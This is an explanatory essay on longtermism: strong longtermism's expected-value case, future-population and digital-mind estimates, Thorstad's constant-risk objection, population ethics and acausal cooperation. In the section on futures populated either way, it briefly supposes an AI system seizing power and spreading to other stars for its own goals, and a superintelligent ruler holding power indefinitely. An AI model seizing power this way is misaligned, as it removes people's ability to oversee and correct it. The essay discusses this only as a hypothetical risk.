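# Longtermist arguments for impartial concern for digital minds and future populations, and how far they rest on acausal reasoning

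## What the arguments claim, and the terms they use

Longtermism is the view that people today should care a great deal about how the far future goes, largely because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Its defenders usually ask who gains from an act and by how much, giving everyone the same weight. A smaller body of work reaches similar advice by treating a person's choice as evidence about what similar reasoners choose in parts of the universe that nobody here can ever reach. Philosophers call such reasoning *acausal* because the choice here does not cause the choices there.

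Both bodies of work bear on a decision a donor with $100 might face. She can buy insecticide-treated bednets, which protect families from malaria now, or pay for work that very slightly raises the chance that civilization survives, and with it a potentially enormous future population. Much of that population might consist of *digital minds*, minds that run on computer hardware as either emulated brains or designed systems. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious.

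*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) compares two ways to spend $100. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. The alternative is to put the $100 towards a $250 billion programme to strengthen healthcare systems. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and assumed that the programme would cut that risk by 1% of its value. Each $100 would then reduce the risk by roughly 2 in 10 quadrillion. If humanity stays on Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and never gives rise to digital minds, that reduction adds about 0.02 lives in expectation, nearly as many as the bednets save. On the paper's main estimate, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, it adds 200 million.

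This method calculates an act's *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The donor could apply the same method to work that improves the future without reducing the risk of extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats preventing extinction as one approach and explores a complementary one, improving the futures in which humanity survives.

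### Impartiality and its four parts

In the donor's arithmetic, a life half a million years from now counts as much as a life in Malawi today. This relies on *impartiality*, which means giving equal weight to equal interests regardless of who has them, where they live, when they live, and what they are physically made of. These are four commitments, and people often accept some but reject others.

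Impartiality between persons is the most familiar kind. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Utilitarianism.net's *Henry Sidgwick* quotes him, in modernized wording, as allowing an exception when there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. Giving equal weight to each person's good therefore doesn't require giving everyone equal shares. If a dollar helps one person more than another, an impartial donor gives it to the person it helps more.

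Impartiality between places is harder to find in people's behaviour. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give rather little to distant strangers. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) takes this contrast as a sign that most people are altruistic to some extent and care more about what is near. The places in question can include ones outside an agent's *light cone*, the region of space and time that the agent can affect by physical causes. Some galaxies may lie permanently outside it, since no physical influence travels faster than light. Acausal arguments give practical weight to the question of whether suffering there matters, even though no donation will ever reach it.

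Longtermists rely most visibly on impartiality between times. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, describes the interests of people millennia from now as counting, from an impartial perspective, as much as our own. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount a distant benefit because it may never arrive. Whether public policy should set pure time preference at zero remains in dispute, with a substantial literature on both sides.

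Impartiality between physical makeups means that what a mind runs on does not affect how much its interests count. If a digital being is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, its pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human. This does not settle whether any particular computer system has interests at all. Philosophers disagree about what would give it interests: a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, consciousness more broadly, or perhaps desires and agency that need no consciousness. Greaves and MacAskill build this part of impartiality into their terms by using "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. A reader who objects to that usage can still follow their argument, but with a smaller estimate of the future population.

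A person can accept all four parts and still doubt that adding happy people to the world improves it. Someone with a *person-affecting view* thinks that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. She can give people in the year 3000 the same weight as her neighbours, provided they are going to exist, and think they lose nothing if they never exist. Impartiality also need not apply to every part of life. The Global Priorities Institute explicitly leaves room for personal interests and duties to one's own community, so a donor may favour her own children and still be impartial when she gives to charity.

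### What strong longtermists claim

*Strong longtermism* is the thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important present choices. Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to begin at some surprisingly distant date, such as a century after the decision. Their main version is about value: in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money that is not restricted to a particular cause, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately for a *deontic* version, about what people ought to do. Someone could accept the claim about value and reject the deontic one, for instance because she thinks morality permits people to do less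 than the best.

Strong longtermism is a comparative thesis. Greaves and MacAskill think that other options do many times more good than bednets, not that bednets do little good. Weak longtermists claim only that far-future effects are one important consideration among others.

Even the strong thesis may require less of society than its name suggests. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume the premises of the usual argument and conclude that key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to a few technological dangers, such as engineered pandemics and unsafe artificial intelligence. Society could do this while spending less than 2% of world output in total, and the far future could still have no bearing on most everyday decisions. Showing that nearly every choice depends on the far future would require further, more speculative arguments.

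### The moral route

The longtermist case, with its assumptions laid out separately, runs as follows.

- M1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them, wherever and whenever they live, and whatever their physical makeup.
- M2. In expectation, the far future contains vastly more moral patients than the present, and many of them may be digital.
- M3. It is better, other things equal, if more beings with good lives exist, and better if the beings who exist have better lives.
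- M4. Some acts open to people now would change the probability that this population exists or does well, and the effect would not fade with time.
- M5. The better of two acts is the one with the higher expected value.
- Conclusion: effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important present choices.

This route assumes impartiality and reaches its conclusion from the large numbers involved. Someone who gives future welfare less weight just because it is in the future rejects M1. Someone with a person-affecting view rejects the first half of M3, which matters a great deal if the donor's money goes to preventing extinction and much less if it goes to improving lives that will exist anyway. Greaves and MacAskill start from total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and then argue that their case survives several departures from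 that view. They are less confident about M5, and concede that their case may need its assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

M4 is the main empirical premise. Most of what people do now will probably make no predictable difference in ten thousand years. Acts that change the chance of human extinction are an exception, because extinction is permanent and humanity's survival can be expected to last a very long time. The effects of helping to bring about either state last as long as the state does. None of the five premises mentions agents outside the donor's light cone.

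### The acausal route

Suppose instead that the donor cares only about reducing suffering, and that those around her already suffer so little that further effort achieves almost nothing. In an example from Oesterheld, an agent like this can produce either one more unit of what she values or 100 units of what other agents value, by helping to create a society that lives happily, makes art and does science. By her own values, she should choose the one unit.

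But suppose that beyond the donor's reach lives an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting experiences. The art lover's world is already full of both, but also of misery, which she could relieve while giving up little that she values. If the two think in similar ways, the donor's generosity towards values she does not share is evidence that the art lover is generous too. The donor then has reason to expect that more suffering will be relieved across the universe if she helps build the happy society than if she refuses. Oesterheld's proposal, now known as *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), extends this reasoning from two agents to a great many. Its main assumptions are these.

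- A1. The universe contains many agents whom a given agent can never affect, who hold different values and reason much as that agent does.
- A2. Because of this similarity, the agent's choice to serve the others' values is evidence that they make the corresponding choice.
- A3. Such evidence is a reason for choosing, even though the choice has no effect on what the others do.
- A4. The agent cares, at least to some extent, about what happens in the distant regions where the others live.
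- A5. The agents know enough about one another's values, and can serve them cheaply enough, for all of them to come out ahead if they all cooperate.
- Conclusion: the agent best promotes its own values by also giving weight to the others' values, as if it were impartial among them.

Decision theorists disagree about A3. Many think that only the effects of an act can count in its favour, and they regard the art lover's decision as a fact that the donor cannot influence.

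Full impartiality also requires slightly more than A1 to A5. Those premises support giving others' values *some* weight, but an agent might still give her own values more. Oesterheld replies that A2 applies to this choice too: if she favours her own values, that is evidence that the others favour theirs. He concludes that every cooperator should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, the numerical measures of how much each agent values each outcome.

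A4 limits which agents the acausal route applies to. An agent who cares only about her own comfort on Earth gains nothing from what happens in another galaxy, however closely her reasoning matches that of its inhabitants. Its partial agent may care about unusual things, or mostly about herself, but some of her concern must extend beyond her own surroundings. The premises therefore already include a modest form of impartiality between places.

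### Acting impartially and being impartial

The two conclusions can support the same donation, but they differ in whom they protect. A donor who follows the moral argument weighs the interests of moral patients, while one who follows the acausal argument weighs the values of agents who cooperate on the same reasoning, because doing so serves her own values. Oesterheld compares the second donor to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because people around her punish anyone who does not. He considers himself an altruist in the ordinary sense, but does not think this kind of cooperation makes someone an altruist.

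ECL and impartial concern also differ in which beings count. Young children and non-human animals mostly do not reason about correlated choices, and neither does a philosopher who rejects A3. ECL by itself gives an agent no reason to help them for their own sakes. They benefit only if some cooperating agent happens to care about them, and the same would be true of a digital mind that could suffer but took no part in such reasoning. In one of Oesterheld's examples, sadists play a cooperation game in which the reward is time spent torturing a victim. If their decisions correlate strongly enough, it is rational for each sadist to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture, so impartiality among the sadists' values harms the victim.

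Acausal reasoning is also not the only way to get partly selfish people to support shared ends. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who care mostly about private projects and slightly about something that everyone values. It argues that they could end up funding the shared good through ECL, but also through taxes or, less easily, voluntary contracts, both of which work by ordinary causation.

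### When the ideas arose, and the question they leave

Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* appeared in 1874, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004). In it he argued that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though he granted that our effects on posterity are more uncertain. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 against discounting future welfare merely because it is in the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that every year's delay in settling the reachable universe forgoes a vast number of good lives, but concluded that utilitarians should try to make eventual settlement more probable, even if that slows it. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis argued, from somewhat broader moral assumptions, that what matters most in expectation is the general path our descendants follow over millions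 of years or more. Oesterheld's paper, published in August 2017, built on Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 idea of "superrationality". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work notes that "multiverse-wide superrationality" was renamed ECL, and that the topic is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

Bostrom and Beckstead made the longtermist case without ECL. This is good evidence that the central argument can stand alone, but it does not show that every related conclusion can. If acausal reasoning were a mistake, that is, if A3 were false, whatever follows from M1 to M5 would be unaffected. The advice to serve the values of unreachable agents would lose its support for anyone who did not already share those values. Conclusions with both causal and acausal support, such as the prospect of partly selfish people paying for what everyone values, are harder to judge,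 because whether they survive depends on how much ordinary causal mechanisms could achieve by themselves. Oesterheld points out that a person who thinks A3 is probably false may still have reason to give ECL some weight.

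## How a vast future population becomes the main moral consideration

Greaves and MacAskill got the figure of 200 million expected lives for the donor's $100 by multiplying a tiny reduction in extinction risk by an enormous number of future people. Critics dispute the number of people, the value of the reduction, and the assumption that adding those people makes the world better.

### Counting future people

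The simplest way to estimate the future population is to multiply the years civilization has left by the number of people alive at any one time, then divide by the length of a life. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people throughout. If each life lasts a hundred years, that comes to 10^16 people.

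Larger estimates add other stars and digital minds. If minds run on computers, the size of the population depends on how much energy civilization can capture and how much computing each mind needs. Bostrom had made such an estimate ten years earlier in "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and he estimated that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. One star could then support 10^25 human-like minds at once, and all the stars together could support 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, then each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives. If the population is limited to biological people, with ten billion per star, each century of delay still loses 10^23 lives.

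Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes well under 1% of the available resources, while extinction wastes all of them. He concluded that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His later totals cover the whole period in which civilization could use these resources. The 2013 paper estimates 10^52 lives of ordinary length, for a future in which most minds run on computers, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives 10^58.

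Greaves and MacAskill use lower figures and set out the assumptions behind each one. They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimated how long civilization would last in each setting and how many people it could support.

| Setting | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological people | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
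| Solar system, biological people | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar system, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way, biological people | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

In the scenario where humanity stays on Earth, it lasts about a million years, a typical span for a mammal species, with a population close to the 11 billion that the UN projects for 2100. Spreading through the solar system would give people over two billion times as much sunlight as they have now, and the Sun has more than five billion years left in its present phase. The Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars, and an interstellar civilization could last until the stars burn out, in roughly ten trillion years. Digital minds raise the totals because they could live in more kinds of places and turn energy into conscious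 life more efficiently. Newberry's population figures are conservative estimates of what each setting could hold, not predictions that civilization will fill it.

The donor's decision depends on the expected number of future people, and the largest scenarios account for most of that number. A 50% chance that no future people will exist halves her estimate. But a 1% chance that a trillion people live in every century for 100 million years multiplies the Earth-only figure by 100, and a 0.01% chance that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people by itself. A forum essay, *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, goes further, arguing that a one in 10^16 chance that 10^56 people will live is enough for an expected population of 10^40.

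Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, which is their main figure. They also test a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, because they do not want their case to depend wholly on speculative scenarios. The restricted estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

The main figure depends more on space settlement than on digital minds. A one-in-a-trillion chance that biological people fill the Milky Way is enough for an expected population of 10^24, even if no computer is ever conscious. Newberry's scenarios with digital minds but no space settlement give at most 10^18. The two are related, though, since digital minds would survive very long journeys more easily than biological people.

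### From a cut in risk to lives per dollar

A version of this argument now appears alongside work by its critics in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025). The asteroid calculation in the 2021 version is the easiest to check because astronomers have counted most of the dangerous asteroids. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that found over 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across and covered more than 99% of the sky for those at least 10 km across.

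The remaining chance that an asteroid of 10 km or more hits Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion, the figure in *Paper summary*, a digest of their argument. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 3 in 10^19. With 10^24 future people at stake, $100 saves around 300,000 expected lives, or 3,000 per dollar, compared with 0.00025 per dollar for bednets.

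The same calculation is less impressive with smaller populations. The table gives expected lives per $100 for all three of Greaves and MacAskill's examples.

| Use of $100 | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
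| Bednets, near-term lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill note that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1–10%. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They use a more cautious 0.1% for the coming century, then assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by 1%, from 0.1% to 0.099%. They acknowledge that the 1% is a judgment with no hard data behind it.

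Greaves and MacAskill reply that a sceptic has to assume very low numbers to reverse the result. With a population of 10^14, a 0.001% risk and a 0.001% proportional reduction in that risk for $1 billion, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable. Their case also depends on how little society was spending on long-term work in 2021, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best such work.

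### If extinction risk never falls

These calculations all multiply a reduction in near-term risk by the whole expected future population. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. Preventing extinction this century saves the rest of that area. But if another catastrophe is likely to follow in the next century or the one after, preventing this one may save little.

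David Thorstad built his objection on a simple model that he credits to Ord. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that every century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up the expected value of all the centuries gives

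V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century plus the same prospects it had at the start, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. Multiplying that by fr gives a gain of fv. The risk level cancels out because a higher risk makes the cut larger and the expected future shorter in the same proportion. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the gain is 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

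Many longtermists think current risk is high. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction. Thorstad aims his argument at people who combine estimates like these with the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. The argument also affects people with lower estimates, because a long expected future requires a very low risk. An expected future of 10^4 centuries, as in Newberry's Earth scenarios, requires a constant risk of about 0.01% per century, and one of 10^8 centuries requires one in 100 million. *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, distinguishes the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over a long period. The gap is easy to underestimate. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting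 another billion years, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

Thorstad addresses the objection that later centuries could be worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk, and if it grows with the square of time, 4.5v. With the square of time and a 0.2% risk, the cut is worth 49,950v, so growth raises the value of the cut most when risk is already low. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10% is worth only five-ninths of v when value is constant and risk starts at 20%. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth.

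A sudden jump in population would make much more difference than gradual growth. On Newberry's figures, the solar system can support a billion times as many biological people per century as Earth. If humanity reached that population after ten centuries, and faced a 20% risk in every century before and after, it would have about an 11% chance of getting there, and the 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth roughly ten million v. Light takes about a thousand centuries to cross the Milky Way, and at a 20% risk per century the chance of lasting that long is about one in 10^97, which is too small for even the largest population in the table to offset. Constant high risk therefore rules out an astronomical gain only if large populations take a long time to arrive.

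#### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile high current risk with astronomical value is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilization gains the power to destroy itself and ends if it learns to control that power. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, a safe future is worth about 10,000v, and the 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching it. The cut is therefore worth about 200v, two thousand times as much as in the constant-risk model.

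The gain falls quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, from 160v for two centuries to 27v for ten, 3v for twenty and 0.1v for fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend a great deal on surviving it. The other faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does about today's risk.

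Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect risk to fall so far and so soon. One answer is that humanity will become wiser. He finds this short on detail, and tries to test it with particular virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire, such as unity. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so if either began to act for all of humanity, it would be looking after less than seven times as many people as before. Even for a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be only twentyfold. That could make extinction matter up to twenty times as much to its government, but the argument works only if risk falls by a much larger factor.

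Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic answer. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should shift resources towards safety. In his model, this can eventually drive risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments but doubts that it covers the right dangers. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technologies. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

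Thorstad does not address the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by placing civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. This is a large omission for longtermists who expect such AI. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a superintelligent ruler could hold power for as long as civilization lasts. Such a ruler might also suppress later threats, though people might not want to live under it.

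A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, makes a point similar to Aschenbrenner's. As people get richer and smarter, they should spend more on not dying, until more safety costs more than it is worth. If the future is very valuable, that point could come at an extremely low level of risk, well below the 0.01% Thorstad uses.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that longtermists do not need to show that the time of perils is real or even probable. A 1% chance of very high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In Thorstad's example, a 1% credence in the 200v scenario adds 2v, twenty times the gain under constant risk. If risk after this century fell to one in a billion, a 1% credence would add about 200,000v.

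Thorstad answers that an initially implausible claim needs substantial evidence before anyone assigns it a 1% probability. Chappell replies that his point was about how expected value works in principle. He also accepts that very large claimed stakes can sometimes be a reason to assign a correspondingly tiny probability, but he finds the stakes of extinction much more credible than the stakes in such cases. They disagree mainly about how credible a long, safe future is, which the expected value formula cannot settle.

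Confidence that extinction risk will stay constant also needs defending. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which criticises Thorstad, starts from the 0.1% annual extinction risk in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, roughly as long as farming has existed. Someone who applies the rate forever is therefore almost certain that humanity will go extinct within that time. A figure that economists chose for discounting is a weak basis for that much certainty.

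Even if Thorstad is right, preventing extinction might still be a better use of money than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If that is treated as a cut in extinction risk, with a constant risk of 20% and ten billion lives per century, $100 saves about 0.05 lives, twice as many as the same money spent on bednets. This is far fewer than a trillion lives, and a small change in the assumptions could make bednets the better choice. Thorstad accepts that such work may be valuable, but denies that its value is astronomical unless risk is going to fall.

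### Whether extra happy lives make the world better

Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse. The second war kills only another 1% of the people alive at the time, so it is many times worse only if the absence of later generations counts as a loss.

Greaves and MacAskill's main calculation uses the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by total welfare. On this view, the absence of a happy life counts as a loss equal to the welfare that life would have contained. Parfit called one consequence of the total view the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each at a welfare level of 100, have half the total welfare of two trillion people at a level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, so the total view ranks the larger population's world higher. This could matter in practice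 if digital minds turn out to have welfare and are cheap to create, because a society that wanted the highest total might choose to create enormous numbers of them with very little welfare in each life.

Someone can reject the repugnant conclusion and still want to prevent extinction. The donor is choosing between a future with people and one without, and Greaves and MacAskill assume that the average future life would be well above neutral. A philosopher might hold that a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. This view avoids Parfit's conclusion in its original form, but still allows an enormous population to be valuable if its members' lives are good enough.

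People with person-affecting views disagree more deeply, because they think people who never exist lose nothing. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on such views, the case for preventing extinction may be no stronger than the case for the best near-term options.

Extinction would still kill everyone alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $100 for AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the catastrophe is extinction, that saves 0.008 of today's eight billion people in expectation, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. But a survey of AI researchers that they cite gave a median risk estimate of 5%, fifty times theirs. With that figure and the same proportional reduction, $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as bednets. A donor who counts only people alive now could therefore fund the same work for reasons that are not longtermist.

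#### Futures that are populated either way

Greaves and MacAskill have another reply that still concerns the far future. Some catastrophes would leave a large population alive. An AI system that seized power might settle other stars in pursuit of its own goals and create a huge workforce, perhaps almost all digital minds. A dictator might do something similar and then pass control to a system built to preserve his ideology. Work that makes such outcomes less likely or less bad improves how future lives go, so its value does not depend on whether adding more lives is good.

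A difficulty for this reply is that present choices also affect *who* will exist. Even a small change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations two policies produce entirely different people. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody in the worse future is worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill think this counts against the strict view, since it would imply, for example, that climate policy cannot make things better or worse for almost anyone alive a century from now. A broader person-affecting view matches people in one future with people in the other and compares their welfare, so it can favour the happier future even though the people in that future are different.

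Many people are also drawn to the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good in itself to create a happy one. This *asymmetry* can make the far future matter as much as it does on the total view, while changing what to do about it. If one in a thousand of 10^24 future people has a life not worth living, that is 10^21 miserable lives. Under the strictest form of the asymmetry, the happy lives do not make up for these at all, so the survival of civilization looks bad in expectation. Someone with this view has a strong reason to prevent terrible futures but, as far as future people go, perhaps no reason to prevent an empty one. Defenders must explain why a possible person's suffering counts against creating them while their happiness does not count in favour. A milder version lets the happy lives offset the miserable ones without making a larger population an improvement. Greaves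 and MacAskill's reply about AI works under either version, since improving a civilization that will exist anyway is worthwhile whether it starts out good or bad overall.

#### Long lives and copied minds

The stakes may also be very large on person-affecting views, though for a different reason. Bostrom pointed out in "Astronomical Waste" that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, if technology could extend life indefinitely. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Each of them might then have billions of years of experience, so the expected benefit to people who already exist would be astronomical. His advice about speed is therefore different for person-affecting utilitarians, who want civilization to be safe but also want progress to come soon enough for people now alive to benefit.

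Carl Shulman extended the argument to digital copying. Suppose a person's mind is scanned and run on a computer, which then runs two copies that go on to have separate lives. Some philosophers hold that when one person divides like this, two people shared the same body and thoughts all along. On that theory, both copies count as people who existed before the division. Repeated copying could then produce a vast population, every member of which a person-affecting view has to care about. Other philosophers think that the original person ceases to exist and two new people begin. If so, neither copy existed before the division, and the argument fails.

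Shulman also considered distant aliens. Some may already exist, or come to exist whatever people on Earth do, and may live for a very long time. Human civilization could eventually help or harm them through signals or spacecraft, which gives the donor a causal, person-affecting reason to care how civilization develops. Only the acausal arguments cover aliens outside humanity's light cone.

All three possibilities are speculative, and copying requires both conscious digital minds and a particular theory of personal identity. They weaken the claim that person-affecting views obviously favour the short term. But they do not give someone with such a view the same priorities as someone with the total view, because extending a life, copying a mind and preventing extinction are different projects.

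### Partiality to people alive now

A donor may accept everything so far and still think she is entitled to help people alive today first. She could give them priority by adopting a rate of pure time preference above zero. With an annual discount of 0.1%, welfare 10,000 years from now counts for less than 1/22,000 of the same welfare today. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate would defeat their argument, and that a rate of zero is close to essential. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, makes impartiality between times an explicit premise. Almost all moral philosophers accept this premise, but economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% supported a zero rate.

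Partiality towards one's contemporaries is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the special concern people have for their families and fellow citizens. If it means giving present people a fixed amount of extra weight, its effect depends on the size of that weight. On the restricted population estimate, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as bednets, so a donor who counts one living person as equal to a hundred future people would still choose AI safety. On the main estimate, the ratio is 40 trillion. If she doubts the figures for AI and looks instead at pandemics on the restricted estimate, bednets save more expected lives per dollar even without extra weight for present people.

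But partiality may be a permission to favour some people rather than an extra weight on their interests. Parents feed their own child without first calculating how many strangers they could help. Greaves and MacAskill answer with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise is that an agent ought to choose an option close to the best when an enormous amount of value is at stake and she can secure it without breaking a serious moral rule or giving up anything of great personal importance. Its second premise is that decisions about charitable money and careers meet these conditions. In these decisions, then, people ought to choose options close to the best, and if strong longtermism is true about value, those are the options that do most for the far future.

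They support the first premise with the example of wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. The premise applies only where no serious moral rule stands in the way, so it does not justify atrocities for the sake of the future. The second premise is most plausible for a donor who has already decided how much to give and is only choosing where, because she gives up little of her own by funding AI safety instead of bednets.

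The children who would have slept under the nets give up much more. Some philosophers think that tiny expected benefits to a great many people should not outweigh large benefits to a few. Funding the nets noticeably lowers the risk for particular children, while the alternative gives each possible future person an almost negligible chance of benefiting. Greaves and MacAskill respond that people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though each person's contribution makes only a tiny expected difference to anyone else. They concede in a footnote that nobody in these examples passes up a chance to save many identified people. That difference may matter, because passing up such a chance is what troubles many people about the donor's choice. The argument also leaves the earlier disputes about numbers unresolved. If extinction risk stays high for the next fifty centuries, the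 stakes may be too low to override anyone's permission to favour the present.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual longtermist reasoning may be stronger for institutions such as governments than for individuals. A government has no children or personal projects to favour, and it can spend enough to change the risks by more than a tiny amount. But many people think a government owes more to its own citizens than to anyone else, including people who will live a million years from now.

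## Whether digital minds would count, and for how much

Newberry's estimate of future lives in the Milky Way is a billion times larger with digital minds than with biological people only, and Newberry counts a mind running on a computer as a life like any other. Which figure the donor should use depends on whether a digital system could be a moral patient, how much welfare it could have, and how to count beings that can copy themselves or run at different speeds. Someone may be sure that a perfect emulation of her brain would matter but not know whether two identical emulations would matter twice as much.

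### Whether a computer could be a moral patient

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, endorse a principle that Bostrom earlier proposed with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Like the fourth part of impartiality, the principle leaves open whether any computer could be conscious, so the case for digital minds also needs a claim about what produces consciousness.

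Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) argues that functional organization produces conscious experience. Functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. It is specified by the number of parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. On his view, any system that shares a conscious brain's organization in enough detail has exactly the same experiences, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

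Chalmers argues that a silicon duplicate of his brain would be conscious. He imagines sitting at a basketball game while chips replace his neurons one at a time, each responding to every input exactly as the old neuron did. At the start he vividly sees the players' red and yellow uniforms. On the assumption that the duplicate would feel nothing, by the end he experiences nothing, although he still cheers and talks about the colours. If his experience vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron would have switched off a whole field of consciousness, and swapping it back would restore it. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with a jump like that. If his experience faded gradually, then halfway through he would see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red. He would be rational, attentive and free of any malfunction, yet wrong about nearly everything he was feeling.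 Chalmers finds both possibilities too implausible to accept, so he rejects the assumption.

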